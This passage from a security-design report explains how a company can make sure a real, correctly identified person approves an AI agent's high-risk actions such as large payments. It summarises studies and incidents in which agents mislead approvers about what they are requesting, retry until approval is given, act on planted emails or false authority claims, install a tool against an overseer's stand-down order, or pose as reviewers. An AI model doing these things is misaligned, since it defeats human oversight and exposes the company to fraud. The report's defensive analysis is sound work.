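### What the payment system needs to know about the key

Devices usually meet condition (ii) with a signing key. At enrolment, the payment system receives a public key, possibly through a laptop the agent controls. It needs evidence that the matching private key is in the device, because the key could otherwise belong to the agent. The manufacturer provides this evidence through attestation, a signed statement of where the key was created and how it may be used.

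It also matters whether the approver can take the private key out of the device. Some cryptocurrency wallets, for example, let their owners write down a recovery phrase that recreates the key. A finance manager who was tired of approval prompts might give the phrase to the agent so that it could approve its own requests.

A device that is secure only if the approver is honest provides weak I-HITL. A device that remains secure when she tries to delegate her approvals to the agent provides strong I-HITL. The key affects this as follows:

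| Key | Honest approver | Approver who tries to delegate to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Fails condition (ii) | Fails condition (ii) |
| Attested, but she can extract it | Meets it | Fails it |
| Attested and non-extractable | Meets it | Meets it |

Under strong I-HITL, the finance manager can still approve a bad payment, but she can't plausibly claim afterwards that the agent used her key without her. It doesn't stop her from lending the device to her deputy, because the deputy is also human.

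Some passkeys, the login keys that phones and browsers store, sync across their owner's devices. NIST doesn't allow these at the highest of its three authentication levels, because a key that syncs can be exported. Our company shouldn't allow them for payments either.

### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues assessed the devices and apps that people commonly use to log in or approve transactions:

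| Device or method | I-HITL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It shows the action and signs after the approver enters a PIN on it |
| Ledger hardware wallets | Strong, with a purpose-built app | They have their own screen and controls, and an attested key that can't leave |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Strong on Android; on an iPhone, only if the operating system is intact | It shows the action and requires a fingerprint or face for each signature |
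| Bank card reader with its card | Weak | The approver could give the agent use of the card and PIN |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | The approver can't see what the key is signing |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Neither | The service gets no evidence that the key is in the approver's phone |
| Codes from an authenticator app | Neither | The code isn't tied to any action |
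| Codes by text message or email | Neither | The agent may be able to read them, and there is no key |

World's app also falls short, chiefly because of what it displays and how it takes confirmation.

The result for security keys matters most to our company, which might have given these small tokens to its approvers. The keys are very hard to copy, and software can't press their buttons. But a button press only signals "yes", and the approver relies on the laptop to describe the payment, so an agent that controls the laptop can describe a different one. The tokens are still good for logging in and may be adequate for approving help-page corrections, but the six finance staff need a device with a trustworthy screen.

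A push-approval app such as Duo could give the company strong protection on Android if the company trusted Duo to check the phone, display the request and report the answer honestly. But the company would have no proof of its own to show an auditor.

The researchers tested the Countersign prototype on one Android phone, one iPhone and one Ledger wallet. The core of the service took about 1,000 lines of code and each app about 150, so the design is not especially complicated. The phone versions depend on Google's or Apple's certificates and on an unmodified operating system. Android lets the service request fresh evidence with every approval that the operating system is unmodified, but this evidence reflects the system's state when the phone last started. Apple attests the app only once, at enrolment, and offers no evidence that the operating system is intact.

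A dedicated device with its own screen avoids this dependence, and six would be a small purchase for a company that makes $2 million payments. The company would also have to change its payment system so that it checks the signatures.

### One payment from enrolment to execution

Suppose the finance manager uses a company Android phone with Countersign, and that no agent runs on it.

1. At her enrolment appointment, the payment system sends the phone a random challenge. The phone creates a key pair in its secure hardware and returns the public key with an attestation. The payment system checks that the private key can't leave, that every use requires a fingerprint or face, and that the genuine app created it. It then records the public key under her name.
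2. Months later, the agent requests the $2 million payment. The payment system stores the request and writes a message containing the amount, the supplier, the account number and a one-time number. It sends this to the phone, possibly through the agent's computer.
3. The phone displays the message, and the app prevents other apps from drawing over it.
4. She compares the amount and account with the invoice and puts her finger on the sensor. The reading goes directly to secure hardware, so other software can't imitate it.
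5. The hardware signs the exact text on the screen.
6. The payment system checks the signature against her public key, the message against the stored request, and the one-time number against those already used. It also checks a fresh report on the phone's condition. If everything agrees, it makes the payment.

If the agent changes the amount before it reaches the finance manager's phone, she sees the changed amount. Even if she approves it, her signature covers a message the payment system didn't send, so the check fails.

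### Approving exactly what executes

The signature protects the company only if the payment system carries out what she signed. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that it does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this problem with a rule called dynamic linking. Payment providers must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either must invalidate the code.

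For a batch of payments, the rule requires the code to cover the total amount and the payees, but not explicitly each payee's share. A company that pays several suppliers together should therefore have its approvers sign the full list of payees and amounts. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has explained that the regulation prescribes no technical method and doesn't require the payer's device to compute the code, so a bank can comply without supplying a trusted device. The regulation also lets providers exempt dedicated corporate payment processes that regulators consider equally secure, which may include our company's.

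The company can apply the same principle to its other high-risk actions. An engineer's approval should cover one exact version of the software, and approval of a supplier's new bank details should cover the full account number.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that does this for any agent action and runs on a separate machine from the agent. The gateway writes each requested action in a standard form, stores it and calculates a digest, a short string that changes if any detail changes. The approver's phone signs a challenge containing the digest. The gateway then executes the stored action. If the agent submits different details, the gateway rejects the request.

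The gateway also writes the card that the approver reads. It takes the card's contents from the stored action, lists every recipient and flags invisible characters. Any explanation from the agent goes in a separate box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 609 simulated cases in which the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting something else. When the approver read the agent's own description, 54% of these requests succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% succeeded, all of them actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval.

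No people took part. The approver was a program that compared the whole card with the task, and the researchers describe it as better than any person. When they instead simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation, the rate stayed at 0.54 even with the trusted card. Removing the explanation lowered it to 0.05. This seems to conflict with AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. Our company could show the reasoning in the approval app on the laptop but not on the phone.

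In another simulation, in which the agent described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when it showed everything. The two details in the European rule may be enough for a simple payment, but they convey little about an email or a software release.

A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the separate phone in almost every test, because none of the tests let the agent tamper with that computer's display. Breckenridge and colleagues' theorem covers the case in which the agent can tamper with the display, so the argument for the phone rests more on proof than on measured results. An auditor can also check the signature later.

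In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some of these requests looked harmless but broke the instructions because of what the agent had done earlier. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user wanted to withhold.

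| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The improvement from the summary is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. But exact details alone clearly weren't enough. The finance manager's screen could show the account number accurately without showing that somebody changed it three days ago. The payment system should add that fact from its own records.

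### A valid signature from the wrong person

An impostor who has enrolled as the finance manager would pass all six steps. The protocol would still be approval-binding, because a human saw the message and approved it, and the theorem does not cover who that human is.

Breckenridge and colleagues' model contains only one human and one device, so there is never any doubt about whose device it is. For our company, this is the most important limit of their result. They acknowledge that a service with many users needs to know which human has which device, and they treat that link as a setup assumption. They suggest enrolling the device from a session that the user authenticated before the agent took control, or having the device collect a biometric and share it with the service. Both methods require the service to have already identified the right person.

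Kodathala and colleagues' proofs also assume that, at enrolment, only the holder of the device can register the first key for an account. Otherwise, the agent could register a key of its own. Even with this assumption, the proofs don't establish that the holder is the person named on the account.

Attestation can't link a device to a person, because a manufacturer can certify that a phone is genuine without knowing who will carry it. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, quotes NIST's definition of authenticator binding, which associates an authenticator with a "subscriber account". Identity proofing has to establish whether that account belongs to the right person. NIST therefore treats registering a device at enrolment as part of the enrolment process.

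The European payment regulation requires providers to ensure that only the user is linked to the device. They must create the link in a secure environment under their responsibility, such as their own premises. To do so remotely, they must use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a device. That works for adding a second phone but leaves open how the provider first identified the customer.

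The fingerprint check on each approval also doesn't prove that the enrolled person gave it, because the phone compares the finger with prints stored on the phone, not with the company's reference photograph. If the impostor's print is the one on the phone, he passes every time. The company could instead compare a live picture with the reference photograph before each payment. That would make lending the phone harder, but it would also let an attacker use a generated face to try to get past everyday approvals, which otherwise don't depend on a face.

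It is better to link the finance manager to her phone once, during the in-person identity check. After the examiner checks her documents and photographs her, the manager should store her fingerprint on a blank company phone, create a signing key and sign a test message while the examiner watches. The examiner then records the public key beside the photograph. If the phone leaves the room before the key is recorded, or she registers it from home the next day, the company has weaker evidence that the person it checked controls the key.

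### Whether inattention matters more than identity

Genuine approvers let so much through that a sceptic could say the company is working on the wrong problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests (40.3%) that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport, but about a third of the participants let the agent read their recent bank transactions.

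*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. Other users switch approvals off, as people had in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that handle files.

For accidental mistakes, the sceptic is probably right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the approver is an impostor who approves everything, and that honest approvers accept 24% of unsafe requests, the best result in Hossain and colleagues' study. About 24.8% of unsafe requests then get through. Removing every impostor lowers this to 24%, while halving honest approvers' error rate instead lowers it to about 13%.

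The calculation assumes that the impostor has no connection with the unsafe request. An impostor who has spent months getting enrolled so that he can approve a particular payment will approve it however clearly the card on his phone describes it.

Good identity checks don't prevent inattention either. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that repeated its requests until one succeeded. It always succeeded when the gateway set no limits, and with limits it still succeeded at a rate of 0.45 to 0.60, even though the approver was the right one and the card was accurate. The results suggest that a correctly enrolled person with a secure device can remain a weak point. They can't tell us how often a real finance manager would give in, because the approver was again a program with error rates the researchers had assumed. The company needs to work on both identity checks and inattention, and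 most of the remedies for inattention are cheap.

Asking for approval less often can help, provided the company still asks about the actions that matter. Another simulation assumed that approvers tire as prompts accumulate. Asking about every action let 35% of attacks through, while asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% through, mostly in actions that no longer required approval. Which policy let fewer attacks through depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire.

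Letting approvers set their own standing rules is a less promising way to cut the number of prompts. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive requests they were asked about.

The gateway's default settings allow one waiting request per session and three per approver, and lock the agent out after three refusals. Our company can be stricter, since the finance staff rarely see a $2 million payment. It could allow each of them one waiting request at a time and have someone investigate the first refusal before the agent may ask again.

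## Requiring more than one approver

Two of the six finance staff must approve each $2 million payment because, even when the screen is trustworthy, the person looking at it may be an impostor or may not be reading it.

### What the two-person rule assumes

Security specialists call requiring two approvers dual authorisation or two-person control. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes it as a defence against insiders, in which a command runs only after two authorised people approve it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. For example, a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap changed its code to redirect funds to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change, according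 to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry standard for protecting software from tampering.

The rule assumes that the two approvers are different people, that a mistake in enrolling one doesn't make a mistake in enrolling the other more likely, and that each decides independently.

Software standards deal with the first assumption most directly. SLSA's *Source* requires "two different trusted persons" to agree to any change to protected code, but leaves it to each platform to identify its users. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* warns that one person may control several accounts and approve their own changes. In a common version, someone controls a robot account that has permission to review code and adds its approval to their own. An older SLSA text tells software producers to map every account to a unique person, but doesn't explain how to establish who that person is.

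Our company should never count an AI agent as one of the two approvers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using its model Claude to help review routine code changes. An AI reviewer may catch mistakes that a tired engineer misses, but it doesn't provide a second human decision.

SLSA does not address reviewers who collude or approve without looking. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the clearest display still approved 24% of unsafe requests. If two approvers make mistakes at that rate independently, both will approve about 6% of unsafe requests (0.24 × 0.24), but if the second copies the first, the rate stays at 24%. The real rate is probably between the two, because a request that misleads one careful reader will often mislead another. The approval app can at least hide the first answer until the second person has responded.

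### Why the log can look correct

Suppose the log shows that the finance manager approved the payment at 10:02 and her deputy approved it at 10:09. The two signatures come from different keys on different company phones, and both are valid. Any of these could have happened:

- Two women each read the request and approved it.
- One woman had enrolled twice with two sets of documents. She approved the payment on one phone, waited seven minutes and picked up the other.
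- The deputy had used the finance manager's morphed passport to collect a replacement phone in her name, then approved the payment twice.

To find out which of these is true, an auditor has to compare the live photographs from enrolment, or ask both approvers to come to the same room at the same time. Checking the signatures again won't help. A single meeting of all six finance staff would expose anyone who had enrolled twice, unless she sent a stand-in.

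An agent can also pose as several people. According to the login company WorkOS, the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test used one of its fake accounts to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found no malware.

### How likely two false approvers are

Suppose any enrolment has a 1% chance of being false. The figure is invented, but it allows a comparison of different arrangements.

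If the company names two particular approvers, each approval has a 1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that both approvals are false is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the errors have a shared cause that affects both approvers, such as a bribed examiner who enrolled them both. The shared cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring, which leaves each approver with about a 0.9% chance of a separate error. The chance that both are false is then:

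0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 11 in 10,000.

Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause, so halving the separate errors would barely change the total. Removing the shared cause would bring the total below 1 in 10,000.

If any two of the 20 approvers can release a payment, the company has to consider the whole pool. With independent errors:

1. The chance that none of the 20 is false is 0.99^20 = 0.818.
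2. The chance that exactly one is false is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 = 0.165.
3. The chance that at least two are false is 1 − 0.818 − 0.165 = 0.017, or about 1.7%.

That is about 170 times the risk with two named approvers, because 20 people form 190 possible pairs and a fraudster needs only one pair.

Two false approvers in the same pool may be unconnected, and then neither can count on the other's approval. But a fraudster who has enrolled one accomplice knows what worked and may well repeat it, so errors in practice are probably less independent than the calculation assumes.

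One impostor paired with a careless colleague may be a bigger danger than two impostors. With two named approvers, the chance that exactly one is an impostor is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. If the honest approver approves 24% of unsafe requests, an impostor and a careless colleague would together approve about 48 in 10,000 unsafe requests, compared with 1 in 10,000 for two impostors.

Nobody knows how many enrolments are false, because a successful false enrolment looks like a genuine one and companies can count only those they discover. Laboratory tests measure how often a product stops an attack, but not how many applicants are impostors. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often false enrolments share a cause, either.

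### How existing schemes identify the people

The EU AI Act's two-person requirement covers remote biometric identification, which means picking someone out of a database without their active involvement. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14(5), two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also wouldn't cover our company's check of an approver's face against her own passport, because the European Commission's examples exclude systems for verifying a claimed identity.

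Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Automatic log entries may be enough to record their separate checks. The log must identify both people, but neither the article nor the recital specifies how to verify their identities, so someone with two accounts could produce both entries.

Anthropic uses two-party control to protect its model weights, the numerical parameters that someone could steal to run a model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. These controls make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

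The report doesn't explain how Anthropic verifies its employees' identities, who may act as the second party, or whether the two parties must come from different teams. The security standard behind these controls leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, including anyone who can request temporary access to the systems that process the weights. An impostor hired into such a job would also be out of scope. Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish its enrolment procedures, but outsiders can't judge how independent its two parties are.

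The internet's root key has much better public documentation. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered the answers. The chain of signatures starts with the root key. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four kinds of role to gain access to the hardware and use the key:

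1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the hardware and the material that activates it.
3. Three of seven crypto officers use their physical keys to retrieve the activation material from safe deposit boxes.

Nobody may hold more than one of these trusted roles. Candidates appear in person before security staff, who check identification such as a passport or driving licence. ICANN also checks their previous employment, references, education and, where the law allows, finances. It repeats the background checks at least every five years.

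The crypto officers are volunteers from the wider internet community. IANA is the ICANN function that runs the ceremonies, and its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes people from the three organisations involved in managing the root zone. IANA publishes the volunteers' names and countries, so people who know them have a chance to notice an impostor. Its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says IANA will keep their references confidential, so outsiders can see who was chosen but not the evidence for each person's identity. ICANN's description of the identity check doesn't mention passport chips, morph detection or searches for duplicate faces.

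ICANN puts the chance of finding a large enough group of conspirators below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. A rough calculation gives about 1 in 11 million, by multiplying three probabilities: about 0.38% that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest, about 0.95% that each pair of controllers includes at least one dishonest person, and 0.25% that a particular administrator and a particular witness are both dishonest.

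This multiplication assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'. If a shared cause had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of corrupting everyone needed, the risk would be at least 100 times ICANN's limit. The calculation also covers only dishonesty, and false identity is a slightly different problem, but choosing people from separate organisations should help with both.

The ceremonies typically take three to four hours, and each crypto officer attends one or two a year. A company can't hold one for every supplier payment, but it can still separate roles, make checks in person and involve people from different organisations or departments.

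### Choosing the company's two approvers

A smaller pool gives a fraudster fewer possible pairs, but makes it harder to find two available approvers when a payment is due. The table keeps the 1% error rate and assumes that each approver is away one working day in five and that errors and absences are independent.

| Who may approve | Chance that at least two are false | Chance that at least two are at work |
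|---|---|---|
| Two named people | 1 in 10,000 | 64% |
| Any two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Any two of six | 15 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Any two of 20 | 169 in 10,000 | Nearly 100% |

The company can improve on this by requiring at least one approver whose identity a long-standing colleague has confirmed in person. Suppose three of the six finance staff meet that condition, which lowers each one's chance of being false from 1% to 0.1%. If every payment needs one of these three plus any other member of the finance staff, the chance of a usable false pair falls from 15 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A suitable pair would still be at work on about 99% of days. The 0.1% is another invented figure, but the example shows how a company can make approval more secure without limiting it to a very small group.

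Using different identity-proofing routes reduces the risk that a single failure affects both approvers. All six finance staff bring a passport to the same office, so one bribed examiner or faulty document scanner could affect any pair. The company could use a different examiner for half of them, along with different evidence, such as a driving licence and a former employer's confirmation. Sending both approvers through the same remote verification product would add little independence, even if they used different documents.

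Checking all 20 live photographs against each other for duplicates takes 190 comparisons. At NIST's maximum false match rate, the chance of any false alarm is about 2%. The check won't find two accomplices who each enrolled with their own face under a false name.

Fixed pairs of approvers make sense for the most serious actions, especially changes to the list of approvers, which are rare and can usually wait. The company might require approval from the finance manager and one particular engineer, enrolled by different examiners. Fixed pairs protect better than rotation against false enrolments, but they give genuine employees years to conspire. To reduce collusion, myctrl.tools' copy of the NIST control advises organisations to consider rotating these duties. Replacing one member of the pair each year, after a full identity check, would provide some of both protections.

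These measures have different costs:

| Measure | Delay | Privacy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different proofing routes | Slower enrolment, but no delay to payments | The company collects more kinds of personal records | Some pairs can't approve together |
| One approver enrolled by someone who knows them | A meeting, and perhaps a journey | The colleague learns who can approve payments | Payments stop if all the approvers who qualify are away |
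| Small pool | Longer waits during holidays | Colleagues can more easily guess who approved | Falls sharply with only two people |
| Duplicate search | A wait if a match needs investigation | The company stores and compares everyone's face | Little effect |
| Fixed pairing | The action waits for two particular people | Anyone who learns the names knows whom to pressure | Both are at work on 64% of days in the example |

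An exception to the two-person rule can undo the protection it gives. SLSA gives the example of a project that exempts documentation from two-person review, which lets someone submit a malicious program disguised as a documentation file. Our company lets one person approve help-page corrections, so its software should limit those approvals to changes in the page's text. SLSA also warns about administrators who switch a review requirement off, make a change and switch it back on. Turning off the two-person rule should therefore require two people.

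## Replacing credentials, handling urgent requests and removing false approvers

Suppose the finance manager leaves her company phone in a taxi. Her signing key can't leave that phone, so she needs a new key on a new phone. Replacing a lost device is a second enrolment, because the company again has to decide whether the person asking for the key is really her. If a stranger gets the new phone, he holds a valid key in her name, however carefully the examiner checked her passport the first time.

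### Why the weakest recovery route matters most

Suppose the company replaces phones in two ways. At the office, an examiner compares the applicant with the live photograph from enrolment, and an impostor would succeed one time in 1,000. The help desk also takes requests by telephone and asks a few personal questions, which an impostor would get past one time in ten. He would choose to call, so making the office check ten times stricter wouldn't reduce his chances.

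Adding a check helps only if everyone has to pass it. If an impostor has a 10% chance of passing each of two independent checks, he has a 1% chance when the company requires both and a 19% chance when it accepts either.

Emailed reset codes are a particularly poor way to replace a password when the agent can read the mailbox. Breckenridge and colleagues planted hostile messages in tests of ten models, and agents built on five of them used an emailed code to reset the user's shopping password at least once.

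IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, notes that recovery in person is much harder to attack at scale than recovery online, though fraud is still possible. Scale matters less to our company, since a fraudster may need only one replacement phone. But to get it in person, he would have to show his face to an examiner and risk arrest, which a telephone call doesn't require.

### What NIST requires for account recovery

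NIST treats adding a device and recovering an account as separate processes. If the finance manager has a spare device, she can log in with it and register a new phone. That login must be as strong as the new phone's intended use requires, or as strong as her account allows if that is lower. NIST recommends that everyone keep at least two ways to log in, so the company could register a spare device for each member of the finance staff at the enrolment appointment and lock it in a safe.

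Recovery is for people who have lost the devices they need. NIST recognises four methods:

- A saved code, which the person received earlier and keeps offline.
- An issued code, which the service sends when needed. It lasts at most 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
- A recovery contact, a trusted associate who receives a code on the person's behalf.
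- Repeated identity proofing. If the service kept a good biometric sample or copy of the documents, it may repeat only the step that links the person to them.

The minimum requirement depends mainly on how carefully the service proofed the person originally:

| Approvers | Proofing level | NIST's minimum for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Six finance staff | 3 | A face or other biometric comparison with the sample from the first on-site appointment |
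| Nine engineers | 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus another login factor, or repeated proofing |
| Five others | None | One code |

The finance row assumes that finance staff's accounts also use the highest authentication level. The engineers' row applies even to engineers with the best hardware tokens, so an engineer could use two codes to replace a token that nobody can copy. Both codes might pass through a laptop the agent controls. Our company should require engineers to repeat the face comparison, either at the office or in an attended video session with a teammate who knows them.

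NIST also lets a service offer other recovery methods, such as speaking to its staff, but only after a documented risk analysis. Every recovery must trigger a notice that explains how to dispute it. For the finance staff, the notice must also go by post. The company could wait two working days before letting the new phone approve payments, to give the real finance manager time to object.

Reporting a loss should be much easier than getting a replacement. NIST advises services to treat a lost device as stolen, and a person needs only one login factor to report the loss. Failing to cancel a compromised device usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. Our company's help desk should therefore be able to suspend any approver's key after a phone call, but it should not be able to issue a new one.

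### What happened when help desks reset credentials

Okta, the login company, warned in August 2023 that callers had been trying to get service desk staff at several of its American customers to reset every additional login factor for highly privileged users. Some of the callers then misused administrator accounts.

In the same month, an intrusion disrupted production at Clorox, the American cleaning-products maker. Clorox sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025, alleging that the contractor's staff had reset login factors and given passwords to a caller without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably.

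Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, suspended online orders for about six weeks after an intrusion in April 2025. It estimated the loss of operating profit at around £300 million, before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. His evidence is clearer about the impersonation than about what the third party did.

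These attackers wanted access to company networks, not authority over an AI agent, but a help desk that can reset an employee's login can often reset an approver's too. The cases also can't show how often such calls succeed, because companies rarely publicise the ones that failed or did little damage.

### Approvals by voice or video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. The employee had been suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said its internal systems had not been compromised.

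The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. That check needed to happen before the first transfer, through a channel the fraudsters didn't control. Stricter checks of the employee's identity wouldn't have helped, because the real employee sent the money.

People are poor at recognising such fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people distinguished real from generated material with 55.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so people may do no better overall than guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for still images.

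Imitations of a particular person may be more relevant to our company. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and a real recording to come from the same person about 80% of the time, and identified cloned voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

Training makes people somewhat better at spotting generated faces, but they still miss many of them. In an experiment by Gray and colleagues (2025), people with ordinary face recognition ability identified 31% of generated faces as fake without training, and a group given five minutes of training identified 51%. Among people with exceptional ability, the figures were 41% without training and 64% with it.

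Most of this research uses recordings or pictures of strangers. The finance manager might do better with a chief executive she has known for ten years, although she could blame a bad connection for anything that sounds odd. Generators have also improved since these experiments, so the company shouldn't let a payment depend on whether she thinks the voice is real.

### Handling an urgent request

Suppose the chief executive appears to call the finance manager at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon and asks her to send a supplier $2 million before the banks close. The company's procedure could be:

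1. She tells the caller that nobody can approve a payment on a call, and enters the request in the payment system.
2. The system sends the exact amount and account number to the enrolled phones of two finance staff, who sign or refuse there. The second approver relies on the invoice and the company's records, not on the finance manager's account of the call.
3. If either of them doubts that the chief executive wants the payment, they call back on a number the company already held. They don't use a number from the call, a message or a meeting invitation, or one that somebody changed recently.
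4. If they can't reach the chief executive, the payment waits.

The callback is useful evidence but doesn't replace a signature, because someone may have taken over the telephone number. NIST classifies login codes sent over the telephone network as restricted and tells organisations to expect the risks to grow.

Urgency should never reduce the number of signatures or let someone use an unenrolled device. The company can prepare for emergencies by having enough approvers. Under the pairing rule from the previous section, a suitable pair of finance staff is at work on about 99% of days. If the company suspends the finance manager's key, and she is one of the three staff whose identities a long-standing colleague has confirmed, the figure falls to about 96%, so most urgent payments can still go ahead.

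Software emergencies are harder to postpone. If a release takes the service down at three in the morning, waiting until the office opens could be expensive. The company can keep one enrolled engineer on call and approve in advance a return to the previous version.

A telephone call can still be enough to stop a payment, since an impostor could use it only to cause a delay.

### Approvals that reach an AI system second-hand

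The agent might receive an email saying that the finance manager has approved the payment, or another agent might report that she has. Either message is only a claim of approval, and the claim could be false, out of date or about a different payment.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude models should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from Anthropic or from the operator (the business deploying Claude), Claude should normally trust that text no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary of a request to be more cautious, because it would usually accept that request from the user anyway. Similarly, our company's rules let almost anyone stop a payment.

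Instructions inside emails, documents and search results count as information, not commands. The same applies to the outputs that a copy of Claude receives from its subagents, the copies it directs. "The finance manager approved this" in an email is therefore a report for Claude to weigh.

The rules give less protection when the directing copy tells its subagents that the finance manager has approved. It counts as their operator or user, so they have some reason to believe it, and if it has misread an email, they may act on its mistake. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

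Tests of other agents suggest that the problem is common. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents tasks with added text that cited someone's authority. In the 89 scenarios where the text named a family or household member, agents took a step without the user's permission 40.3% of the time, averaged over 16 models. The rates were similar whoever the text named. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a two-week red-team study summarised by Kodathala and colleagues, found that agents accepted a claimed identity and acted on it.

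An agent can also mistake ordinary conversation for approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had just presented a tool as the solution to a problem. The project leader replied "continué", which the leader often used to mean "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and began installing the tool in the same turn, even though a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down.

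Our company's payment system accepts signatures only from enrolled phones, so the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgment here. An agent that wrongly treats a payment as approved can submit the request, but the system won't send the money.

### Removing a false approver

Suppose the company checks one of its nine engineers without warning and finds that the man using his token isn't the man in the enrolment photograph. A stand-in attended the enrolment appointment eight months ago and later gave him the token. Since then, the false engineer has approved 140 actions. Changes to the list of approvers also required his approval, along with the finance manager's.

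The company should respond in this order:

1. **Suspend the whole account.** NIST's suspension rules are mainly for lost devices, and someone who logs in with another valid device can ask to reactivate the suspended one. An impostor with a spare token could therefore restore his own access. The company should block every device on the account, end open sessions and stop any action he has approved that hasn't run yet. Once it confirms the fraud, it must cancel the credentials permanently.
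2. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone deletes the account, the company should copy the enrolment photograph, document scans, signed approvals, login records and recovery requests to storage that neither he nor the agent can alter. It should also recover the token if possible.
3. **List everything he approved.** The company should take the list from its own signed records. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify.
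4. **Rank the actions by how hard they are to reverse.** Actions that are still causing harm, or that the company may soon be unable to reverse, come first.
5. **Have someone else review them.** The reviewer should have enrolled through a different examiner, with a colleague confirming their identity. Neither of the people the false engineer helped add to the list should take part.
6. **Search for other enrolments made the same way.** This includes replacement devices as well as first enrolments. NIST requires services to record when they linked each device to an account and recommends recording the network address or device it came from, which may reveal a connection between two accounts.

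The ranking for this engineer might look like this:

| What he approved | Number | What can't be undone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the list of approvers | 2 | Anything those two people have since released | Suspend both, repeat their proofing and list their approvals too |
| Software releases still in use | 4 | Any data they have already exposed | Review today, or return to an older version |
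| Earlier software releases | 37 | The same | Review this week, including any code that survives in later versions |
| Standing permission for routine help-page changes | 1 | Little | Cancel now, because it keeps working after his token stops |
| Individual help-page corrections | 96 | Little | Check a sample |

If he had been one of the finance staff, the review would start with recent payments, because a bank is more likely to recover money that the recipient hasn't moved. Large payments would still need review even though a second approver signed them, since that approver may have been careless.

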